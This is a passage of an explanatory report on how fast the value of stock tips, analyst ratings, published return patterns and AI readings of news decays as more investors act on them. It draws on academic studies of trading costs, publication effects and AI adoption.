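After a broker's recommendation, the price has tended to move too little at first. Womack (1996), in *Do Brokerage Analysts' Recommendations Have Investment Value?*, studied 1,573 changes of recommendation by analysts at 14 leading American brokerages from 1989 to 1991. Prices moved sharply at once, although few of the recommendations contained new facts, and then drifted further in the same direction. The drift was 2.4% over about a month after new buy recommendations and −9.1% over six months after new sell recommendations. Investors who missed the initial move could therefore still gain by following the recommendation, unlike those who bought a *Mad Money* pick after its jump, who would have done better to do nothing.

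Analysts rarely issue sell ratings, which may make each one more informative. Sell ratings are also harder to profit from. An investor who doesn't own the share has to sell it short, which means borrowing it, selling it and buying it back later, ideally at a lower price.

In *Can Investors Profit from the Prophets?*, Barber, Lehavy and colleagues (2001) used 361,620 recommendations published between 1985 and 1996 to calculate how much of the drift an ordinary investor could keep. They sorted shares every day by analysts' average rating and assumed that an investor bought the best-rated group, trading at the close on the day a rating changed, which excludes most of the initial jump. The best-rated shares still earned an excess return of 4.13% a year, and the worst-rated −4.91%.

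Most of the advantage came from fresh ratings. Shares that had joined the best-rated group within the past five trading days beat the market by 1.41% a month. The margin was 0.94% for those that had joined six to ten trading days earlier, 0.60% at 11 to 21 days, and 0.34% after that. Interpolating between these figures suggests that the advantage halved in roughly two weeks.

An investor who always acted a week or half a month late earned an excess return of about 2% a year, and one who acted a month late earned less than 1%. Neither figure is reliably different from zero. Delay mattered less for the worst-rated shares, which still lost about 2.5% a year relative to expectations when the investor acted a month late.

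Trading costs turned even the prompt investor's gain into a loss. Keeping up with the ratings meant replacing the whole portfolio more than four and a half times a year. Each round trip (buying a share and later selling it) cost an estimated 1.31% of the share's value, including commissions, the gap between buying and selling prices, and the effect of the investor's own trades on the price. These costs added up to 6% a year, so the excess return after costs was −1.9%. Updating the portfolio only once a month lowered the costs to about 3.6% a year, but it also lowered the return before costs to between 2% and 2.5%. To break even with daily updates, an investor would have needed round-trip costs below about 0.9%.

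These costs don't count against the advice for someone who is going to trade anyway. A person with savings to invest this month pays to trade whichever share they buy, and Barber and colleagues point out that they would do better to choose one with a good rating. The same published rating can therefore help a saver even if it leaves someone who trades because of it worse off.

### Small shares and the cost of correcting a price

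Ratings made the most difference among small companies. Barber and colleagues found no reliable difference between the best-rated and worst-rated shares among the few hundred largest companies. The overnight jump after Cramer's tips was also larger for small companies, at 6.69% for the smallest fifth and 0.67% for the largest.

One reason is that few shares in a small company are on offer at any moment, so a burst of buying moves the price further. Another is that these shares are expensive to trade. Barber and colleagues estimate that buying and later selling a share costs 0.73% for large companies and 4.12% for small ones. If a tip shows that a small company's share is 3% too cheap, a trader who buys it loses money after trading costs, so the price can stay too low for weeks.

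An overshoot lasts for similar reasons. On the day after a recommendation, short sales rose from 2.5 to 4.2 per thousand shares in existence, which shows that traders knew about the Cramer effect. But the fee for borrowing the shares rose too, especially for those that had jumped most. Short sellers also risk having to buy back at a loss if the price climbs further before it falls. This risk is greatest for volatile shares, and Engelberg and colleagues found that these had larger overnight jumps.

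In the smallest fifth of companies, selling short after the show and buying back 30 trading days later earned more than 4.6%. If the two trades still cost about 4.12% in total, as they had in the 1990s, about half a percentage point was left to cover the fee for borrowing the shares and the risk. An overshoot of that size can persist even when traders know about it, because they would earn little by correcting it.

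### Has the later drift survived?

In *Can analysts pick stocks for the long-run?*, Altınkılıç, Hansen and Ye (2016) examined changes in American brokers' recommendations from 1993 to 2010 and found that the average drift after them was no longer distinguishable from zero between 2003 and 2010. They tested the drift over one, three and six months, and separated it from the drift that follows companies' earnings announcements. Trading became much cheaper after the 1990s, and they think the lower costs attracted traders who competed the profit away. This fits the Grossman–Stiglitz argument that the gain left in the market should fall along with the cost of capturing it.

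MutualFunds.com's *Can Analysts Pick Stocks for the Long Run* (2016) reports two further findings that support this explanation. Some drift remained in the tenth of cases with the lowest trading volume, typically low-priced shares that were still expensive to trade. Drift was generally absent in six other countries where trading costs had also fallen. However, Gocek (2016), in a digest of the study for the CFA Institute, describes the results for rarely traded shares as not particularly robust. Cheaper trading also wasn't the only change. In the 2003 Global Settlement, ten large American brokerages agreed to keep their research separate from their investment banking, which may have changed what a rating meant.

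Some brokers' advice still seems to be valuable. Since the settlement, many analysts have singled out a "top pick" from the shares they rate as buys. Birru, Gokkaya and colleagues found in *Are Analyst "Top Picks" Informative?* that a portfolio of these shares earned an excess return of 17.6% a year, more than ordinary buy recommendations did. That is hard to reconcile with a market that absorbs all published advice at once. But both professional and private investors trade in response to top picks, and the portfolio's average return does not show how much gain was left a day or a week after publication.

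### Tips on social media

Tips from social media often lose money simply because they were bad to begin with. Kakhbod, Kazempour and colleagues (2024), in *Finfluencers*, used a statistical model to separate skill from luck in 72 million posts by more than 29,000 users of StockTwits, a social network for investors. They estimated that 28% of these users gave good advice, worth up to 2.6% a month to someone who followed it. Another 17% had no skill, and following the remaining 55% lost 2.3% a month. The unskilled and harmful users had more followers than the skilled ones.

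These less skilled users posted most around price peaks. Their followers may have pushed prices too high, but the peaks could also have formed without them. The users tended to chase shares that had already gone up, and their posts reflected what many other investors already believed. If followers didn't cause the peaks, the advice would have lost money even for a lone follower.

There is better evidence that influencers themselves move prices slightly. MediaCat's *Influencers can move markets* describes a study of 16 million Instagram posts, in which the most strongly worded posts by the biggest influencers moved a company's share price by 0.5% the next day. After four trading days, the effect was indistinguishable from zero.

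*The Impact of Financial Influencers on Stock Performance* (Gupta and Narain, 2026) found a larger effect for 54 Indian tourism shares recommended by ten YouTube influencers. The shares earned an excess return of 1.81% on the day they were recommended, and the gains then faded. They had also earned 1.12% two days earlier, so either word got out early or the influencers were picking shares that were already rising. The study probably exaggerates the effect because it used each influencer's most viewed and liked videos, and a tip that works is likely to attract more views.

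Some tipsters intend their followers to lose money. In a pump-and-dump scheme, the promoter buys a share, talks up its price and sells to the people who respond. *Who really buys into pump-and-dump stock scams?* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study of 470 such schemes and 110,000 investor accounts, in which some people bought into these schemes more than once. *Social media sentiment and retail trading behaviour* (2026), from the European Union's markets regulator, ESMA, lists market abuse and harm to investors and market stability among the risks of investment talk on social media.

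### How long a follower had

The table shows how quickly a follower had to act and how much value was left. The figures for acting late on brokers' ratings assume trading costs of 6% a year, the same as for acting promptly.

| Tip | Time to act | What was left |
|---|---|---|
| CNBC stock reports, 2000 (Busse and Green) | 15 seconds | Perhaps 0.2–0.3% after costs with perfect timing |
| Dartboard picks (Barber and Loeffler) | Under two days | Part of a 4% rise before costs, some of which reversed |
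| *Mad Money* picks with no other news, 2005–06 (Engelberg and colleagues) | Under an hour | A day late: −1.1% a month before costs |
| Brokers' best-rated shares, 1986–96 (Barber and colleagues) | Half-life of about two weeks | Same day: −1.9% a year after costs; a week late: about −4%; a month late: worse than −5% |
| Brokers' changes of rating, 2003–10 (Altınkılıç and colleagues) | No reliable drift after the initial move | On average nothing before costs, so a loss after them |
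| Strongly worded posts by top Instagram influencers (MediaCat) | Under four trading days | Part of a 0.5% move before costs, then nothing |

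## How much a trading pattern earns after it is published

A return pattern is a rule for choosing shares, such as "buy cheap shares and sell expensive ones", where a cheap share has a low price compared with the company's assets or profits. Investors can follow a rule for decades because they can keep applying it to new shares, whereas a tip about one share from an analyst or television presenter usually loses its value within days or weeks.

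Finance researchers call these patterns anomalies or predictors. To measure a pattern's return, they typically rank all shares by the chosen characteristic, buy the fifth predicted to return the most and sell short the fifth predicted to return the least. The pattern's return is the difference between the two groups' returns. Most market-wide movements cancel out, so the difference is roughly an excess return.

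Academic journals offer a good test of what happens when such a rule becomes widely known. Each article has a known publication date and describes the rule well enough for anyone to follow it. Nobody can observe λ, the share of investors acting on the rule, but it presumably rises after publication. The article also states which years of data it used, which helps to distinguish whether a pattern might disappoint later because too many people followed it or because it was never as good as it looked.

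### Returns before and after publication

*Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) examined 97 patterns from 80 studies, using data up to 2013. It estimated that the average return was 26% lower than in the original sample once that sample ended, and 58% lower after publication. The table applies these percentages to a pattern that originally earned 5% a year.

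| Period | Average length | Average return, basis points a month | Pattern that earned 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sample | 27 years | 58.2 | 5.0% |
| After the sample, before publication | 4 years 8 months | 40.2 | 3.7% |
| After publication | 13 years | 26.4 | 2.1% |

(The raw averages in the third column imply declines of 31% and 55%. The headline figures differ slightly because they come from comparing each pattern with itself.)

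The study is informative because it measures returns separately for the period between the end of the sample and publication. Journals prefer patterns with impressive returns, and some returns are impressive partly by chance. The part due to chance should disappear as soon as the sample ends, before most investors have seen the article. Returns fell by 26% in this period, so luck should account for a decline of at most 26%. It may account for less, because some people may have traded on the pattern after reading a draft or hearing the result at a seminar. McLean and Pontiff attribute the further decline of 32 percentage points after publication to investors who learned about the pattern from the article.

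An investor who bought $10,000 of shares and sold another $10,000 short, following the 5% pattern, would have made $500 a year in the original sample and $210 a year after publication. At most $130 of the $290 drop came from luck, and at least $160 came from other people trading on the pattern.

These limits also give a range for the fall in V, the gain from following. If luck explains the full 26%, the pattern was worth $370, and other people's trading removed 43% of that. If luck explains none of it, the pattern was worth $500, and trading removed 58%. Either way, about half of the real gain survived, before trading costs. The gain need not fall to zero, since the Grossman–Stiglitz argument implies that some reward must remain if the pattern costs anything to exploit.

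The decline took years. In the first 12 months after the sample ended, monthly returns were about the same as before. They were then more than 20 basis points lower until two years after publication. In the third and fourth years after publication they were more than 40 basis points below their original level, but in the fifth they were only about 20 below it. Estimates for single years are imprecise, so this recovery may be noise. The lack of any decline in the first 12 months is more interesting, because the part of the original returns that was due to luck should have disappeared then.

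### Did readers really trade on the patterns?

Short sellers provide the most direct evidence. In the periods the original studies covered, the proportion of shares sold short was 0.14 percentage points higher for stocks a rule rejected than for stocks it favoured. After publication, the gap was about 0.46 percentage points. It had started to widen before publication, which suggests that some traders learned of the patterns early.

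Patterns also began to move with other published patterns once they were published themselves. Before publication, a pattern's return tended to rise by about 0.75% when other unpublished patterns returned 1%, and it hardly responded to published ones. After publication, its link with unpublished patterns almost disappeared, and it tended to rise by about 0.64% when other published patterns returned 1%. One likely explanation is that the same funds trade many published patterns. If so, spreading money across several of them protects an investor less than it used to, because those funds may move into or out of them all at the same time.

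Trading costs seem to matter too. Patterns in shares that were expensive or risky to trade had higher returns after publication, as one would expect if costs kept traders from removing the whole gain. But these patterns had also earned more before publication, so their higher returns afterwards do not prove that they lost less of the gain.

McLean and Pontiff also found that patterns with higher original returns declined more. A pattern that had earned 40 basis points a month more than average lost about 22 more than average after publication. But almost the same extra loss, 21 basis points, had already appeared before publication, so the further drop at publication was about equally large for strong and weak patterns. McLean and Pontiff suggest that traders put the most money into the best patterns. Luck explains the result at least as well as trading by readers does, since the highest original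 returns are also the most likely to contain a lot of luck.

### Publication or cheaper trading?

Most of these patterns appeared in journals around the time trading became much cheaper. In 2001, American exchanges began quoting prices in cents instead of fractions of a dollar, which narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices. *What Drives Anomaly Decay?* (Brogaard, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) found that patterns faded mainly when markets became easier to trade in. *Why Stock Anomaly Returns Fade* (LeCompte) summarises a later version of that study, in which such changes were associated with 61% of the decay in 204 patterns and publication played a smaller role.

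The patterns McLean and Pontiff studied were published at different times, so in any given month some had been published and others had not. Comparing the two groups in the same month holds market-wide trading costs constant. On this comparison, returns were still 53% lower after publication, but the part of the decline that came with publication shrank from 32 percentage points to about 22.

The two explanations, publication and cheaper trading, also overlap, because a trader profits from a pattern only by knowing about it and having low enough trading costs. If the switch to prices in cents mainly helped traders exploit patterns they had already read about, both publication and cheaper trading were necessary, and an exact split between them would mean little.

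### The last gain for early holders

When a pattern fades, people who already trade on it can make an unusually large profit. Julien Pénasse analyses this effect in *Understanding Alpha Decay*. Suppose a share pays $10 a year forever and costs $100, so it returns 10% a year. If 8% would be fair for its risk, the excess return is 2%. Traders then discover the bargain and buy until the price reaches $111, where the share returns only 9%. New buyers get an excess return of 1% instead of 2%, but everyone who already held the share has made 11% from the rise in price.

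If a researcher measures ten years of returns with this price rise in the middle, five years at 2%, five years at 1% and the one-off 11% average 2.6% a year. That is more than the 2% the pattern earned before the price rise, even though it now earns only 1%. Pénasse examined the patterns that researchers study most and found that the measured excess return differed from the true one by about 1.4% a year. By comparison, McLean and Pontiff's average pattern earned about 3.2% a year after publication.

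A lasting rise in price should help followers most when their rule keeps the same shares for a long time, as with buying cheap shares, because a rule that replaces its shares every month leaves them less time to benefit. McLean and Pontiff found some sign that returns from slow-moving patterns declined less after publication, but the difference was not statistically reliable.

Pénasse's argument also weakens the 26% upper bound on luck's share. The bound assumes that traders who learn of a pattern early can only reduce its return before publication. If their buying instead produces one-off gains in those years, the gains could offset the drop in returns as luck disappears, and luck's true share could be above that bound. These gains might also explain why returns held up in the first year after the samples ended.

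Investors can make the same mistake as researchers. The University of Luxembourg's *Understanding Alpha Decay with Prof. Julien Pénasse* (2022) gives the example of funds that choose companies on environmental, social and governance grounds. Money flowing into a popular new type of fund can raise the prices of the shares it holds. This produces strong early returns but makes high returns later less likely.

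### Why returns held up outside the United States

*Anomalies across the globe* (Jacobs and Müller, 2018) tested 241 trading patterns in 39 countries between 1980 and 2015. It found a reliable decline in returns after publication only in the United States, although investors elsewhere can read the same journals. The average US return fell from 74 basis points a month in the original sample to 47 between the end of that sample and publication, and to 29 afterwards, which is close to McLean and Pontiff's result. Combining the other 38 countries in various ways gave estimated changes after publication ranging from a 19% fall to a 42% rise.

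Publication evidently removes a pattern only if investors can trade on it. This is harder outside the United States because short selling is often restricted, company data can be harder to get, and many funds have to stay close to a national index. Jacobs and Müller found that the change in returns after publication was about 15 basis points a month more negative in countries where short selling was feasible. When they compared only larger companies and patterns that had been similarly profitable in the United States and elsewhere, foreign returns fell by an estimated 25% to 38%, though most of these estimates were not statistically reliable. American returns fell by 76% to 82%.

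Luck could explain the first drop in American returns, from 74 to 47 basis points a month, but not why they then fell to 29 after publication while foreign returns stayed between 42 and 56. Researchers found most of the patterns in American data, so luck would have inflated the American returns but not the foreign ones. Foreign returns averaged only 37 to 48 basis points a month in the original sample periods, and the American figure may have fallen back to that level.

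The foreign returns also limit how much of the original American returns could have come from luck. A pattern that existed only by chance in American data should earn nothing in another country in later years. Jacobs and Müller found that the patterns earned about two-thirds as much abroad as in the original American samples, which suggests that luck made up at most about a third of the original returns. Luck's share may be even smaller, because researchers looked for patterns that suited American companies, and some may have worked less well elsewhere for reasons other than luck.

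### How much was luck?

Another way to rule out trading by readers is to test a pattern on earlier data, since nobody in 1950 could act on an article from 1995. Linnainmaa and Roberts did this for 36 American patterns based on company accounts. Jacobs and Müller report that the average excess return was about 60% lower both before and after the original sample period than during it. Leadbetter and Linnainmaa, in *RA Conversations*, describe about half of the patterns as not robust. If luck explains the whole difference in the earlier years, it could also explain the whole decline in the later ones, without any effect from readers' trading. But a pattern can also be missing from earlier data because it did not exist yet, for example if investors had not started making the mistake it exploits.

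Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) compared published trading patterns with ones found by a computer in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* They formed 29,000 ratios from company accounts, without using any theory, and kept those that had predicted returns in the same years as each published pattern. After those years, the published patterns kept 53% of their original return and the computer's patterns kept 51%. Few of the computer's ratios had appeared in a journal, so a pattern can evidently lose about half its return without being published. Luck might have inflated both groups' original returns equally. But traders could also have found the same ratios themselves or learned about similar ones from journals, since many of the computer's best patterns closely resembled published ones.

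Another of their results is evidence that the early returns were not just luck. They took the 20 types of ratio that had worked best between 1963 and 1980. For nearly all of these, similar patterns did not appear in journals until years later. From 1981 to 2004, the returns did not decline on average, but after 2004 they were only 40% as large as before 1981. Returns due to luck would have disappeared in 1981, so for these strong patterns, a change in the market is a much better explanation of the decline. The design does not show whether that change was cheaper trading, the internet or the spread of academic research.

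In *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021) reconstructed 72 patterns and found that the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by its volatility, fell by 43% after publication. The year of publication explained 30% of the differences in decline between patterns, and patterns published a year later declined by about five percentage points more. This fits both explanations, because over time researchers searched harder for new patterns and traders copied them faster.

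Signs of overfitting, or tailoring a rule to accidents in past data, explained another 15%. Patterns faded more if they took many steps to calculate or if much of their past return came from a few shares or a few unusual observations. Measures of how easily traders could exploit a pattern explained almost nothing more. This suggests a way to pick out fragile patterns, but it is weaker evidence about why the average pattern declined. If traders reduced the returns of all patterns by a similar amount, a comparison between patterns would not reveal it.

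Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen found that most published patterns replicate, meaning they show up again when other researchers test them with consistent methods. This is evidence against the idea that the patterns were mostly accidents. It doesn't contradict McLean and Pontiff, because a return can fall from 5% to 2% a year and still be reliably above zero. Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen's method also makes later returns look less disappointing because, as Falck and colleagues explain, it reduces the original estimates towards zero to allow for luck.

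Estimates of luck's share of the original return vary widely. Chen and Zimmermann, cited by Jacobs and Müller, put it at 12%, while Linnainmaa and Roberts put it at about 60%. The lower estimates seem more plausible for the average pattern, given its returns abroad and the long survival of the strongest ratios. The higher estimate may be a better guide for a single new pattern with a complicated formula and a short history.

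### What is left now

Chen and Welch (2026), in *What Useful Alphas?*, tested about 200 published patterns on recent data. They also looked separately at roughly the 3,000 largest companies, which make up 90% of the American market's value. The table gives the median pattern's return in basis points a month, before trading costs.

| | Up to 2005 | After 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| All companies | 48 | 19 |
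| Larger companies only | 26 | 7 |

For a fund that cannot buy tiny companies, the return after 2005 is about 85% lower than the return that made the patterns famous. At that ratio, a pattern that once earned 5% a year would now earn about 0.7%. But the table does not isolate the effect of publication, because it divides returns by calendar date. Journals published some of these patterns as late as 2016, so the post-2005 column includes years from those patterns' original samples.

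Trading costs could easily remove the rest. Chen and Welch cite a calculation by Chen and Velikov that includes companies of all sizes. After 2005, the average pattern lost 1 basis point a month net of costs, or earned about 4 if the investor took care to trade cheaply. Combinations of many patterns earned 250 to 380 basis points a month before costs in the earlier period, and between 0 and 20 net of costs afterwards.

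Among larger companies, the best pattern, based on companies' cash profits, earned 66 basis points a month after 2005, but most of that was probably luck. With 170 patterns to choose from, the best will look good even if none has any value. Chen and Welch checked this with t-statistics, which divide each pattern's average return by its margin of statistical error. The t-statistics would have a variance of about 1 if all the patterns were worthless, and their actual variance was 1.09, so only about 8% of the variation between patterns seemed to be real. On that basis, their best estimate for the top pattern is 6 basis points a month, or 13 if one assumes that a typical published pattern still has a little value.

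To turn a pattern into an excess return, an investor has to decide how much to put into it and how much into the market as a whole. In *Out of Sample Alphas* (2025), the average excess return of 177 patterns after publication was clearly above zero when calculated with later data, but indistinguishable from zero when the proportions were chosen using only data from before publication. A pattern can therefore look profitable after publication even if investors could not have planned for that profit.

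Much of the remaining gain may go to whoever acts first. *Anomaly Time* (2019) used the exact dates on which companies' accounting figures became public and found that the returns came mostly in the first 30 days afterward and, in recent years, mostly in the first five. Chen and Welch's portfolios change only once a month, so they could miss part of this gain. How quickly hedge funds reacted to the figures also predicted their future returns.

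## What has happened to returns as investors adopted AI

Until recently, interpreting company news faster than other people took a staff of analysts or specialised software. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone has been able to ask it whether a headline is good or bad for a share. If many investors act on the answers, prices should reflect them sooner, and investors should earn less from each one. The best-known evidence that this has happened comes from a test of GPT-4 on American headlines.

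### Trading on GPT-4's reading of the news

Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, used GPT-4 to label about 159,000 headlines on 4,123 companies as good, bad or uncertain news for the share price. In the October 2025 version of the study, the headlines run from October 2021 to May 2024. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, so it should not have included how the shares did afterwards. For news released while the market was closed, Lopez-Lira and Tang calculated the return from buying the good-news shares at the opening, selling short the bad-news shares, and closing both positions at the end of the day.

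GPT-4 was very good at telling which way a share would move, but most of the move was over before anyone could trade. Between the previous close and the opening, the good-news shares outperformed the bad-news shares by 3.06 percentage points. During the day they outperformed by another 0.34 points, and about three-quarters of that came from bad news.

Trading costs removed most of this. The strategy replaced nearly all its holdings every day, both those it bought and those it sold short. If a round trip cost 10 basis points, trading used up about 19 of the 34 basis points a day. At 20 basis points a round trip, it used up 38, and the strategy lost money. The gain was also largest for small companies, whose shares are the most expensive to trade. A good headline predicted a return 98 basis points higher than a bad one for small companies and 17 basis points higher for larger ones.

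The strategy's Sharpe ratio before costs fell throughout the period. The standard errors in the table are rough estimates equal to one divided by the square root of the number of years.

| Period | Sharpe ratio | Standard error | OpenAI releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2021 | 6.54 | 2.0 | – |
| 2022 | 3.68 | 1.0 | GPT-3.5 (March), ChatGPT (November) |
| 2023 | 2.33 | 1.0 | GPT-4 (March) |
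| January–May 2024 | 1.22 | 1.5 | – |

Taken at face value, the ratio halved about once a year. If the strategy was as volatile in 2024 as before, a ratio of 1.22 corresponds to a return of about 14 basis points a day, which would no longer have covered trading costs, even at 10 basis points a round trip.

### Did adoption cause the fall?

Lopez-Lira and Tang call this suggestive evidence that AI made the market more efficient, but say that changing market conditions could also have contributed. They did not measure how many investors used AI. Visits to ChatGPT rose about tenfold between November 2022 and the end of 2023, but presumably few visitors used it to trade shares.

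The biggest drop, from 6.54 to 3.68, came too early to be explained by the public trading on ChatGPT's answers. ChatGPT did not exist for most of 2022, and GPT-4 came out in March 2023. Some funds may already have been using older language models, however.

Chance could also explain much of the decline. A straight line fitted to the four ratios, weighted toward the longer periods, falls by 1.8 a year (standard error 0.8), so some of the decline is probably real. Without the last quarter of 2021, the line falls by 1.4 a year (standard error 1.0), which could easily be luck. The evidence for a decline therefore depends heavily on three months of trading that ended before ChatGPT appeared.

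Lopez-Lira and Tang used one frozen version of GPT-4 throughout, so changes to the model can't explain the change in returns. But its labels may have got worse as its knowledge went out of date, because by 2024 it was labelling news about products and executives that were absent from its training data.

### ChatGPT outages and the Italian ban

An outage is a cleaner test because it takes AI away from investors for reasons unrelated to the stock market. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found that trading volume fell during ChatGPT outages, especially in companies with fresh news. *Accounting for AI in the stock market* (Lee) puts the average drop at about 6% over eight major outages between February and August 2023. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) found a similar drop of 5.6% in small investors' trading volume.

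So some investors were certainly trading with ChatGPT's help in 2023. The 6% probably understates how many, because traders could switch to another tool or keep trading without one.

*Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* also found that variance ratios rose during outages. A variance ratio compares how far a price moves over a long interval with how far it would move if each short step were independent of the last. A higher ratio means that a price tends to keep moving in the same direction, so it takes longer to reflect news. This is fairly direct evidence that AI use reduces the kind of drift that the GPT-4 strategy profited from.

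It doesn't show how large the effect is when λ, the share of traders who are informed, is high. In the worked example of the Grossman–Stiglitz argument, the gain from being informed fell by only about 15% as that share rose from zero to a tenth. The Sharpe ratio of the GPT-4 strategy fell by two-thirds between 2022 and early 2024. If only about a tenth of traders were using AI by then, the example implies that AI would account for a small part of that fall, although its settings do not come from real markets.

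Cheng and colleagues also found that during outages, individual trades moved prices less and returns varied less. They interpret both as signs that fewer informed traders were active. The University at Buffalo's *When AI reads the fine print, markets begin to shift* reports that informed trading also declined after ChatGPT's release at companies with long and complicated filings, where AI help is most useful. The two findings are compatible because they cover different lengths of time. Investors who rely on ChatGPT are less informed during an outage. Over months, though, many people gain the ability to interpret a difficult filing, so that ability no longer gives anyone much of an advantage.

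Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT on 31 March 2023. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues found in *The impact of generative AI on information processing* that financial analysts in Italy then used less AI and issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies. In an earlier working paper, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (2023), they estimated that the shares of Italian companies with high exposure to generative AI lost about 9% relative to those with low exposure. The 9% is a poor estimate of what traders earn from AI, because it also reflects how much investors expected the ban to hurt the companies' own businesses.

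### What was left in 2026

Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, ran a stricter version of the headline test on the large American companies in the S&P 500 index. They kept the share prices from January to July 2026 sealed until they had fixed their methods. AI models read each company's news, with names and dates removed, at 9:15 a.m., 15 minutes before the market opened.

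The readings of three commercial models correlated at 0.074 to 0.077 with the overnight move but at about zero with the move after the opening, so a trader who followed them at the opening would have gained nothing. A fourth model, which the researchers trained on earlier news, had a correlation of 0.065 with the whole day's move in the last quarter of 2025. In the sealed test, the correlation was 0.020, too small to distinguish reliably from zero.

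Lopez-Lira and Tang's sample included thousands of small companies. Most of their strategy's profit came from drift after bad news, and they had already found no such drift among the largest companies. This result therefore does not simply extend their series from 34 basis points a day to nothing. Part of the difference between the two studies is due to company size, as it was with Jim Cramer's tips on *Mad Money*.

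Harder kinds of reading may still be valuable. Didisheim (2026), in *The Inefficient Pricing of News*, removed the part of each company's news that the company's existing characteristics predicted. The remainder predicted returns up to 18 months ahead. Lehner and Lopez-Lira (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Time Capsule*, found predictable returns even at companies that many analysts follow, and think the reason is the cost of combining information scattered across many documents. These results fit the Grossman–Stiglitz argument, since labelling one headline now costs almost nothing, while combining hundreds of documents well is still difficult. But trading on predictable returns isn't necessarily profitable after trading costs.

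### Gains that came from memory

A language model may also appear to have lost an edge it never had. Its training data can include what happened to a share after the news it is supposed to judge. The model then does well on old events and badly on new ones, which looks the same on a chart as a real edge decaying.

In *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, Wang (2026) tested for this using trading agents, AI systems that decide what to buy and sell, like those that now trade for retail investors. Agents built on five models traded 56 large American shares in a replay of 2020, 2022 and 2026. They could trade before 598 earnings announcements and after 409 price falls of 3% or more on bad news.

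None of the agents beat the simplest strategies. Buying before every announcement earned 18.1 basis points per announcement after costs, with nearly all of the gain coming in 2020, and the agents mostly did the same thing. When prices fell after bad news, an agent based on Google's Gemini bought 96% of the time, and no agent did better than buying every time.

Wang then gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna only a share's ticker symbol and the dates, with no news. It got the direction right for 59.2% of the announcements before its training cutoff and 53.3% of those after it. A Gemini-based agent that knew the companies' names earned 32.6 basis points per announcement before its cutoff and lost 25.5 after it.

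Lopez-Lira and Tang's strategy had its best quarter immediately after GPT-4's training cutoff, when any later material that had leaked into the training data would have helped most. They checked for such a leak by comparing GPT-4 with the older GPT-3.5. GPT-4 did relatively better in the later part of the sample, which is the opposite of what a leak would produce.

A replay also leaves out any effect the agent's orders would have on the price, so it measures V only when λ is close to zero.

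### How rivals' AI lowers the value of one's own

Shimao's model of AI trading explains why an AI tool can lose value even when its forecasts stay just as good. All investors in the model can see the same public records, and each also has some private information, such as something learned on a visit to a supplier. A more powerful AI extracts more information from the public records. When its owner trades on the result, the price moves towards the AI's conclusion. Other investors can then learn part of that conclusion from the price without doing the computing, so they would gain less new information from a powerful AI of their own.

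When all the quantities are normally distributed, the benefit of upgrading to the stronger AI is

V = (1/2a)·ln(variance left without the upgrade / variance left with it),

where a is risk aversion and both variances are what remains after the investor has seen the price and the private clue. This has the same form as the gain in the Grossman–Stiglitz model, with computing power in place of private research. Let a = 1, and suppose that the upgrade cuts the remaining variance from 1.00 to 0.80 when no rival has it. It is then worth 0.112. Once rivals have upgraded, the price may already reveal enough to bring the variance down to 0.90 for an investor with the old AI. If it is still 0.80 with the new one, the upgrade is worth only 0.059, or 47% less, even though its forecast is just as accurate.

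Shimao also ran an experiment in which neural networks learned to forecast payoffs from market data and then traded. As more investors adopted the larger network, the benefit of upgrading fell from 0.0213 to 0.0119, the 44% decline mentioned earlier. Both networks received the same price and private clue, so the comparison isolates the value of the extra computing. Shimao repeated the experiment only three times, and with fresh training data the networks kept changing instead of settling.

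People without powerful AI get some of its benefit through market prices. For an outsider with a simple forecasting tool, seeing the current price improved forecasts 12.4% more when AI adoption was high than when it was low. For an outsider with an advanced tool, the price was 6.8% less useful when adoption was high, because it added less to what the tool could work out from public records.

The price contains less information because investors trade less on their private clues. In the simplest version of the model, a clue prompts a trade proportional to β/(a·v), where β is how much the clue changes the investor's forecast and v is the variance that remains. If AI has already inferred a company's likely sales from public data, a private clue such as good news from a supplier changes the forecast less, so β falls. A better forecast also lowers v, which encourages bigger trades. Shimao proves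 that, under the model's assumptions, the effect of the lower β outweighs the effect of the lower v when investors first deploy the stronger AI.

In one numerical example, the precision with which prices revealed private news fell from 2.47 to 2.26 when the stronger AI arrived, and to 2.07 after everyone had retrained their systems on the new prices. Much of the second drop came from investors who had not upgraded, whose old AI was now learning from prices that other investors' AI had changed.

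Outside these simulations, Shimao gave GPT-5.2 and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol the same financial data on anonymous companies, along with a made-up private estimate of earnings. Across 50 cases, the newer model's forecast moved about 6% less in response to the estimate. This supports the argument's first step, that better AI relies less on private clues, but it does not show that AI has already changed the information reflected in real share prices.

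### The 18-month half-life

Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, give a formula for how quickly a trading signal loses its value. In this report's notation, where λ is the share of institutions that use AI, the half-life is

h(λ) = ln 2 / [r + δ(λ)], with δ(λ) = N·λ·s·q / k(λ).

Here r is the rate at which the signal would fade without AI, N is the number of institutions, s is how similar their AI signals are (from 0 to 1), q is how heavily they trade, and k is how far a given order moves the price. (Meng and Chen write φ for the share using AI and λ for the effect of orders on the price.)

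The paper assumes that returns decay at a rate of 0.012 a month without AI, which gives a half-life of 58 months. It puts the half-life at 18 months when 70% of institutions use AI and their similarity is 0.6, which implies that AI adds about 0.027 a month to the decay rate. If that addition is proportional to the share of institutions using AI, and similarity stays at 0.6, the half-life is 44 months when 10% of institutions use AI, 30 months when 30% do and 14 months when all of them do. The first institutions to adopt AI therefore shorten the half-life the most.

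Meng and Chen calibrated their simulations to a drop in half-lives from about 60 months to about 18 for signals from 2020 to 2024. They describe this drop as documented and link it to McLean and Pontiff's method, but McLean and Pontiff's data stop in 2013, so they cannot be the source of the 18-month figure. The portfolios and hedge fund returns that Meng and Chen use to check the model are also simulated, with statistics matched to real filings and funds. The simulated returns fade at about the predicted rate, but this mostly reflects what Meng and Chen put into the model.

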